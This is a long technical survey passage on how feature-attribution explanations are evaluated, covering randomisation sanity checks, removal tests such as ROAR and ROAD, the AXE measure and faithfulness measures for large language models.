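1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output of the model and use the same features, for instance words in both cases and not words in one and parts of words in the other.
2. Compare how the methods represent absent features, including their baselines and whether they use marginal or conditional values.
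3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger budget, such as more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

Many published disagreements, such as those between the gradient and Kernel SHAP, would fail at the second step. A stronger candidate is the disagreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in Neely and colleagues' experiment. Both methods scored the same tokens and used the padding token as their baseline, but their average tau on DistilBERT was between 0.05 and 0.22, depending on the dataset. To complete the check, a researcher would rerun Integrated Gradients with more steps along the line and see whether the disagreement remained.

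Even a substantive disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one method is wrong. The conflict between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients over $x_1^2 x_2$ passes all four steps, since both scores are exact and use the same output, features and baseline. The two methods differ only in their path from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey include the path in their general principle for comparing methods, but not in the four steps.

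The check also applies only when methods disagree. If a model is built to deceive both LIME and Kernel SHAP, an auditor who runs them would get matching explanations and have no reason to use the check.

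## What do tests with randomised models show?

Comparing attribution methods with one another won't reveal a mistake they share. Tests with randomised models can check a single method, even when the correct attribution is unknown. A neural network's weights hold everything it has learned, so an explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change when experimenters replace the weights with random numbers.

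In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrate the need for such a test with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, but its output closely resembles some saliency maps and often outlines the object that a network recognised. Someone who judges explanations by eye could mistake this output for a good explanation.

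### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing. They randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation randomises more and more of the network, from the layer nearest the output back towards the input, which took 17 steps on Inception v3. Independent randomisation randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in all the others, which shows how much an explanation depends on each layer.

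They compared the new maps with the originals using four measures. Two were Spearman correlations between the pixels' ranks, one that kept the signs of the scores and one that ignored them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by their averages, spread and how closely they vary together. The fourth correlates summaries of the edges in each map.

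In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained each network until it predicted the shuffled labels of over 95% of the training images. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared each network's explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation of diagnoses from CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it couldn't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

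The most striking results were for guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
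| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the object |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, hardly changed with random weights either. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that neither guided method can help a developer debug a model.

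For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depends on how the maps are compared. On Inception v3, the correlation between the original and randomised models' maps stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when the signs were kept. The correlation without signs stayed high because these methods multiply by the input. Black pixels always score 0, for example, so the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible whatever the model's weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that the multiplication carries patterns from the input into the map. They also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

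Part of this similarity is legitimate. If Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, a black pixel has the same value in the image and the baseline, so it can't have contributed to the difference in output, whatever the model's weights are.

An attribution map can show edges even if the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that slides one three-by-three-pixel filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so all the pixels there get the same score, but it changes at an edge, which changes the score.

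### Why some methods ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that other methods have the same problem as guided backpropagation. They examined methods that pass scores back through the network by a rule other than the ordinary gradient. For most of these, including common versions of LRP, the map barely depended on the weights of the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT.

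Many of the failing methods use what is known as the $z^+$-rule. Each neuron divides its score among the neurons below that contributed to it positively, in proportion to their contributions. For a whole layer, this amounts to multiplying the list of scores by a matrix without negative entries:

$$r_l = Z_l^{+}\, r_{l+1}$$

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75% of its score to the one directly below it and 25% to the other. An explanation of the output "cat" starts with the scores (1, 0), and an explanation of "dog" starts with (0, 1). One layer down, the scores are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Ten layers down, they are (0.5005, 0.4995) and (0.4995, 0.5005), so the two explanations are practically the same.

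Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. The scores that come out of a rank-one matrix have the same proportions whatever scores go in, and only their overall size or sign can differ. Users normally rescale the maps, which removes any difference in size. The last layer, which decides between the classes, therefore has almost no influence on the map.

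They observed this in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They used a version of LRP that follows the $z^+$-rule to explain the outputs "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph, and the two maps were nearly identical. Other researchers had used the same version of LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

Negative scores can prevent the convergence. DeepLIFT doesn't converge when it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass back through the network, but it did when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction. The basic form of LRP, which reduces to gradient times input in many networks, doesn't converge either. Versions of LRP that give some weight to negative contributions still converged at the usual settings, and those with enough weight to avoid convergence produced noisy maps.

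*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, as displays of the input information that the network used rather than as scores of the inputs. It also notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. The maps may well be useful, but someone who wants to know why the network preferred "cat" to "dog" still needs scores that differ between the two.

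### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map might stay the same on MNIST even when the attribution method is correct. The digit is the only thing in the picture, so both a trained network and a random one may respond to it, and a correct explanation would highlight it in both cases. They think the objection may extend to ImageNet photographs with a single centred object.

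In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the experimenters explain. Yona and Greenfeld therefore measure the effect of training on the map $S$ by averaging over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only the natural task for each dataset.

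Yona and Greenfeld designed extra tasks for which a trained network should rely on different pixels from a random one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. For whole digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. They also placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by one of them. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures before training, but the espresso after it.

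They concluded that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. But their criterion is easy to pass, because a method needs only one task on which its maps change. They also relied on example maps, which they compared by eye. A developer debugging an ordinary digit classifier gains little from knowing that the method would have responded to a different classifier.

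The result is also compatible with what Sixt and colleagues found. Yona and Greenfeld chose tasks that should make the early layers of a trained network differ from those of a random one. A method whose output depends on the early layers but not the late ones would pass their test, even if it couldn't separate "cat" from "dog".

### What stays the same in a randomised network

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test ranks methods in almost the reverse order of tests that hide the highest-scoring regions. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when regions were hidden, but worse when weights were randomised. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they have a stake in the result. Their explanation has two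 parts, and both can be checked whichever method one prefers.

One concerns the similarity measures. SSIM is the product of two fractions, one for the patches' averages and one for how their scores vary. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, the second fraction is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, so this fraction nearly vanishes and SSIM with it. A low SSIM is supposed to be good, so a method that returned random numbers would get an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage that has nothing to do with accuracy.

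The other part concerns the network, whose lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test because cascading randomisation begins at the top. The network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ represents these lower layers and $g$ the randomised layers above. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever $g$ is. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the surface of a lake and the grass of a golf course received low scores both before and after.

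Pixels that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from 100 strongly active neurons and 100 others that are one-tenth as active. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it, according to a theorem in the paper.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has such connections, its outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. If a network has barely changed, a faithful explanation of it should barely change either. Adding noise to the explanation would improve its test result but make it less faithful.

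These arguments explain much of the similarity between maps, but not why the maps for the cat and the spaniel match. Sixt and colleagues produced both from the same trained network without randomising anything, so neither noise nor signals that survive randomisation can explain why a method fails to distinguish them.

### Two repairs and a new ranking

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two modified tests to address these problems. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tests work and what they change.

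Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) removes noise from the maps before comparing them. It averages explanations over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, for both the original and the randomised network. It also randomises from the bottom layer up. The gradient and SmoothGrad scored noticeably worse than before, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this measure, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

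Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat{e}$ the one after randomisation, and $p_i$ the share of pixels whose scores fall into the $i$-th of $B$ bins. If the scores are spread equally over two bins before randomisation and over four afterwards, the complexity $\xi$ doubles and $q$ is 1. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful explanation of it should be less orderly.

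Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on the new measure, reversing the best-known result of the original test. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets. Random scores usually ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP by a small margin.

Efficient MPRT can't detect a change that only moves scores around the image, because its bins record how many pixels have each score and not where those pixels are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from a dog's head to the grass behind it, the complexity would stay the same and $q$ would be 0, although the explanation had changed completely.

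Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests. A reliable test should give stable results after small disturbances to the image or the network and different results after large ones. Averaged over their 16 combinations of data, network and methods, the original test scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. The improvement is slight, and in some combinations the original scored higher than one of its replacements.

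### What passing and failing establish

Passing shows that the scores depend on the weights, but not that the scores are correct. A method that computed the gradient and then turned the map upside down would pass as easily as the gradient does. Designers can also modify a method specifically to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP by making the classes compete for each pixel, and both then pass. It claims only that this change may improve the maps.

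Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a method passes a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a new image classifier and finds little similarity between the maps before and after. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but random noise would have produced the same low similarity.

So passing is at most a necessary condition, and the criticisms weaken even that claim. Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, accept that an explanation of a model must depend on the model, but they reject the inference that the map must therefore change a lot in a particular experiment. A faithful map may change very little if the random network responds to the same pixels or produces similar outputs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise argues that a failure on one combination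 of method, network and task doesn't prove that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the explanation at all, not to rank methods. Used this way, the test rules out very few methods. Hedström and colleagues tested ten, including guided backpropagation, and the explanations from all of them changed to some degree.

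A failure counts against a method if the experimenter can show that the outputs or the relevant features changed and the map did not. The proof about the $z^+$-rule comes closest to showing this, because it identifies the step at which information about the class disappears. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list guided backpropagation as a method that fails the sanity check, and trace the failure to its modified rule for passing scores back.

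The test is therefore most informative about methods that modify backpropagation. LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so their scores depend on the last layer. SHAP's scores must add up to the model's output minus its average output, so if randomisation changes that difference, at least one score must change. Scores from LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would all normally change when the weights are randomised, so the test wouldn't help the bank choose between them when they disagree about a loan applicant.

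## Can a method be judged by removing the features it ranks highest?

To choose between LIME and SHAP, the bank could run a removal test without changing the model. It would remove the features that each method ranks highest, run the model again, and prefer the method whose removals change the output more. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes two early versions by Samek and colleagues, one that removes the most relevant features first and one that removes the least relevant first. In the second version, a good ranking keeps the output almost unchanged for as long as possible.

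### Four measures on one review

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a superb funny film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. With every word hidden, the output is 0.50. "Superb" adds 0.25, "funny" adds 0.10, "film" adds 0.05 and "a" adds nothing. Method A ranks the words in that order, while Method B ranks them "film", "superb", "funny", "a".

The deletion test removes words one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the words back in the same order.

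| Words removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Deletion, B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Insertion, A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Insertion, B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Researchers plot each row as a curve and compare the areas under the curves, which the averages approximate. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion, so A does better on both tests.

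For text, DeYoung and colleagues used two related measures in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. With $T_k$ for the $k$ highest-ranked words,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus T_k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{T_k})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability after removing the top $k$ words, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words, and should be small. With $k = 1$, method A scores 0.25 on comprehensiveness and 0.15 on sufficiency, and method B scores 0.05 and 0.35, so A does better on both. DeYoung and colleagues called their measures a reasonable start and left the measurement of faithfulness to further research.

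These tests query the model and need neither ground truth nor human judgement, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg asked of a test of faithfulness. But even in simple cases the measures can contradict each other. Suppose a bank's model gives an application 0.9 if the applicant has a guarantor or owns a house, and 0.1 otherwise. An applicant who has both still gets 0.9 if either one is removed. With $k = 1$, an explanation that names the guarantor gets the best possible sufficiency, 0, but also a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as if it had named an irrelevant feature. If an applicant needs both to get 0.9, the same explanation gets the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.8, and the worst possible sufficiency, also 0.8. The explanation is equally reasonable in both cases, and the scores differ because the features combine differently.

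The test is also partly circular. When $k = 1$ and the test uses the same replacement value as occlusion, comprehensiveness is the occlusion score of the top-ranked feature. Occlusion ranks the feature with the largest score first, so no other method can beat it.

### Strange inputs

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model out-of-distribution inputs, such as photographs with grey patches or sentences with gaps. If the output drops, the removed features may have been important, or the model may have reacted to the unfamiliar input.

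In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, an image classifier that labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

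Thousands of scattered grey dots may confuse a network far more than one grey patch of the same total area, and the methods differ in how scattered their top pixels are. The strangeness of the altered images could therefore lower some methods' curves more than others and put the methods in the wrong order.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal, in a test they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed an explanation for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the result, five times for each setting. The more accurate the new networks were, the worse Hooker and colleagues rated the explanation. They tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs (ImageNet, birds and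 food), along with two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking on all three collections and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge detector. Without retraining, they had seemed to work. Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help, and it made the results worse for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance across the noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues couldn't say why, but they noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

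They conceded that the retrained network isn't the network that produced the explanations. Suppose a bank's data contain both monthly and annual income, and its model uses only the annual figure. An explanation that ranks annual income first is correct. When ROAR removes annual income and retrains, the new model can use monthly income without losing accuracy, so ROAR counts the correct explanation as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem and answered that accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That drop would reveal the redundancy, but it wouldn't correct the score of the method that had found the right feature. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more generally that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model.

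Hooker and colleagues ran an experiment to defend retraining that illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the quantity that determined the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative features. They took this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading. But all 16 features share a strong noise term, and a least-squares model will generally use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four, which makes them suppressor variables. The original model did rely on them, and the test without retraining detected that. A new model can cancel the noise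 using the four informative features alone, so ROAR correctly showed that the other 12 weren't needed to predict the label.

Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89. If an explanation picks out scattered pixels, a retrained network can recover the values of most of them from their neighbours. The explanation will do badly in ROAR even if the original network relied on exactly those pixels.

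### What the removed pixels give away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem with ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR covers it in grey. The retrained network can get the answer from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

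To describe the problem in general, they used mutual information, $I(A; B)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels are missing) and $x'$ the picture after the gaps have been filled. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third can offset the second, but it vanishes if the network can detect from the filled picture which pixels are missing, as it can when they all have the same colour. The left side then includes all the information in the mask's shape.

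Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete pictures.

Their repair makes the gaps harder to see by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The table shows Spearman correlations between the rankings of eight methods, which are the plain and averaged versions of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

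| Rankings compared | Gaps in average colour | Gaps filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of its family if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and the best if the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders. SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may therefore have been due to the grey filling.

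Because retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it from their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time. It also examines the original network, which avoids the objection that a retrained model is a different model.

The higher correlations are good evidence that the mask had distorted the earlier results, but they don't establish that the new rankings are right, since tests that share a bias can also agree. A bias toward smooth maps does seem to remain. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy held until 70% of the pixels had been removed when Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation ranked them. Grad-CAM, whose maps are blurry, did much better, and slightly better than the method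 that the paper proposes. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed their own method's maps, the difference largely disappeared.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a map improved its ROAD score in most of the paper's comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. It can average out errors, so an improvement can be real. But a developer who picks a method by its ROAD score may just be picking the one with the smoothest output.

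### The measures disagree too

Removal measures disagree with one another, just as attribution methods do. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues examined several measures that don't retrain the network, and Rong and colleagues summarise the result as "an alarmingly low agreement". Barr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). Tests also disagreed in Binder and colleagues' work, where guided backpropagation beat the gradient when they hid image regions but lost to it when they randomised weights.

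Some of this conflict is legitimate. Rong and colleagues point out that one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding the most relevant ones, so the two removal orders should rank the methods differently. The applicant with a guarantor and a house is another example. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of replacement for removed features can also determine which methods score best. A developer with two conflicting scores still can't tell from this which method to choose.

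One response is to evaluate the tests themselves. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues published a general procedure for this in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, and it produced the reliability scores they gave to randomisation tests. The procedure needs no ground truth, but a measure can get a high reliability score and still be wrong. For example, a measure that favoured blurry maps every time would score high. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* instead compares methods across many settings, which makes the ranking depend less on any one choice but doesn't remove a bias that the settings share.

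### Predicting the output from the top features

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a measure, AXE, that doesn't remove features. It scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output on real data, and never runs the model on artificial inputs. Suppose an explanation of a loan decision ranks income and debt highest. AXE finds the $k$ most similar applicants in the bank's data, comparing only income and debt, and checks what the model decided for them. If most of them got the same decision as this applicant, the explanation's top features predict it. AXE repeats this for every applicant, using the features ranked highest in that applicant's own explanation, and reports the share of decisions it predicts correctly.

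They give an example with two features and four clusters of points, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model returns 1 if the first feature is positive and 0 otherwise. For the point (2, 2), if an explanation names the first feature, the neighbours come from the two right-hand clusters, where the output is always 1. If it names the second feature, they come from the two upper clusters, where the output is 0 for half the points. The scores are therefore about 1 and 0.5, which is correct because only the first feature affects the output.

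A common alternative called PGI adds noise to the top features and measures how much the output changes. Around (2, 2), small noise never pushes the first feature below zero, so PGI is 0 for both explanations. Larger noise gives them different scores, but then many of the altered points lie where there are no data. Choosing the right amount of noise requires some idea of what the correct explanation looks like.

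Rawal and colleagues also argue that such measures are biased towards particular methods. If a measure scores explanations by how well they match the model on artificial points near the input, one can compute the explanation that scores best. Depending on how the measure chooses the points, that explanation is a version of LIME, the gradient or SHAP, as Han and colleagues' account of the methods would predict. But the same objection applies to AXE, because one could search for the features that best recover the model's output from neighbouring applicants, and this search would win. A built-in winner therefore can't by itself disqualify a measure, which should be judged by whether the winner would be a good explanation.

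Rawal and colleagues used the attack of Slack and colleagues to build ten discriminatory models from three datasets on credit and crime. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, gender or race, but was designed so that LIME or SHAP would identify a harmless feature instead. They then wrote explanations by hand, some citing the protected attribute and some the harmless feature, and checked which got the higher score. AXE gave the true explanations the higher score for all ten models. PGI failed to do so for three models, and its counterpart PGU, which adds noise to the unimportant features, failed for seven. In a separate comparison of seven methods on ordinary models, PGI and PGU also gave surprisingly good scores to random explanations.

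The attack was an easy case for AXE, because one feature determined every decision and so predicted it almost perfectly. AXE measures how well features predict a model's decisions, but a feature can predict a decision without influencing it. Suppose a model uses race and not postcode, in a city where postcode predicts race with 95% accuracy. An explanation that names postcode will score about 0.95, only slightly less than the true one. A lender could therefore hide the discrimination by naming a harmless-looking feature that correlates with the protected one. In Chen and colleagues' terms, AXE rewards explanations that are true to the data. Rawal and colleagues would accept part of this description, since they think the purpose of an explanation is to help people predict the model.

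AXE also has three smaller problems. It ignores the signs of the attribution scores. If a model accepts 95% of applicants, even random explanations score well for accepted applicants, because the neighbours will usually have been accepted whichever features the explanation names. AXE's scores for single predictions are also coarse. On one prediction of diabetes with five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most useful of the four for predicting the model's behaviour, but it leads Integrated Gradients by only one neighbour.

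### How many words does each method keep?

Removal is especially awkward for language models that write text one token at a time, because each new token depends on everything before it. To avoid cutting whole words out of a sentence, Zhao and Shan (2024) devised softer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both rescale each word's score to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each word with that probability, blanks out the rest, and compares the resulting shift in the model's next-token distribution with the shift caused by blanking out everything. If the shifts are 0.2 and 0.8, Soft-NS is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.75. Soft-NC removes each word with the same probability and is higher when the shift is larger.

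Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these measures favour methods that give high scores. Suppose method A gives two words scores of 0.64 and 0.36, and method B gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Both methods rank the words in the same order. But for Soft-NS, A keeps one word on average and B keeps 1.4, so the text that B leaves is closer to the original. For Soft-NC, B removes more words and causes a larger shift, so B tends to do better on both tests. Even an explanation that gives every word a score of 1, and so doesn't distinguish important words from unimportant ones, gets a perfect Soft-NS and a Soft-NC of 1.

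The repair raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$ that is the same for every method:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, A's scores don't change. B's are squared ($\alpha = 2$), so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.64 and 0.36, and the two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ from 0 to 1 and compare the whole curves. On models from the Llama and Mistral families, their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected Soft-NC, while no method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS.

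This correction removes an unfair advantage, but it equalises the expected number of words, not the information in them. Keeping "not" and "superb" gives a model more information than keeping "of" and "the". The inputs also remain unlike ordinary text, which contains no blanked-out words. Huang and Chan run the test once with the model's attention recomputed for the damaged text and once with the attention frozen as it was for the original. Only the first result includes the shift in attention caused by the damage.

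### Answers from memory

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models because a model can disregard the text and answer from what it learned in training. It cites experiments in which models still predicted a sentiment after every word expressing one had been removed, and others in which models answered questions whose inputs lacked the necessary information. Models can also refuse to answer a damaged prompt, or change their answer because a comma is missing. The paper is about self-explanations, in which a model describes its own reasons in words, but the objection also applies to attribution scores.

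Herrewijnen and colleagues recognise that an unchanged answer can count against the explanation rather than the test. If the answer stays the same without the words an explanation attributes it to, those words weren't the reason for it. But if the model answered from memory, a correct explanation would give every word a score near zero. A deletion test uses only the order of the words, and some word always comes first, so a method can't score better for reporting that none of them mattered. A simple precaution is to mask the whole text first. If the answer barely changes, there is almost no effect to divide among the words, and ranking them means little.

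### Training on masked text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from August 2026, changes the model so that it encounters removal during training. It presents Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model trained by the company Guide Labs. During training, a program draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special symbol with probability $t$. The model learns to restore the missing tokens, and so learns to read text with gaps. The paper claims that this makes removal in-distribution "by construction".

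The idea addresses the cause of the main objection. If training succeeds, the model's output for a text with gaps is an average over all the ways of filling them, weighted by how likely each one is. That is the conditional version of $v(S)$, so a removal test on such a model has a definite meaning. The test also shares the conditional version's properties, so removing a word that the rest of the sentence implies will hardly change the output.

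The claim may not hold in practice, because training hides tokens at random, whereas a removal test hides the most informative ones. There are 15,504 ways to hide five tokens in a 20-token sentence, and the one used in the test may be quite unlike the typical training case. The claim also comes from the model's developer. Like consensus training, the approach requires a new model, so it can't fix removal tests on the models that people already use.

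### Eighty wins out of eighty

Researchers continue to use deletion tests to promote new methods. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, study models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The usual approach uses an attribution method to add up each prompt sentence's direct influence on the answer, so it leaves out sentences that influenced only an intermediate step. Their method, CAGE, computes each sentence's influence on every later one, sets negative values to zero, and rescales the influences on each generated sentence to sum to 1. It then follows all paths from the prompt to the answer.

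Suppose a model writes one intermediate step, and 80% of the influence on that step comes from the first sentence of the prompt and 20% from the second. The answer depends 70% on the step and 30% directly on the second sentence. The usual approach gives the first sentence a score of 0 and the second 0.3. CAGE gives the first 0.56 (0.7 × 0.8) and the second 0.44 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2).

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, using three sets of questions. They replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers, highest score first, and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons.

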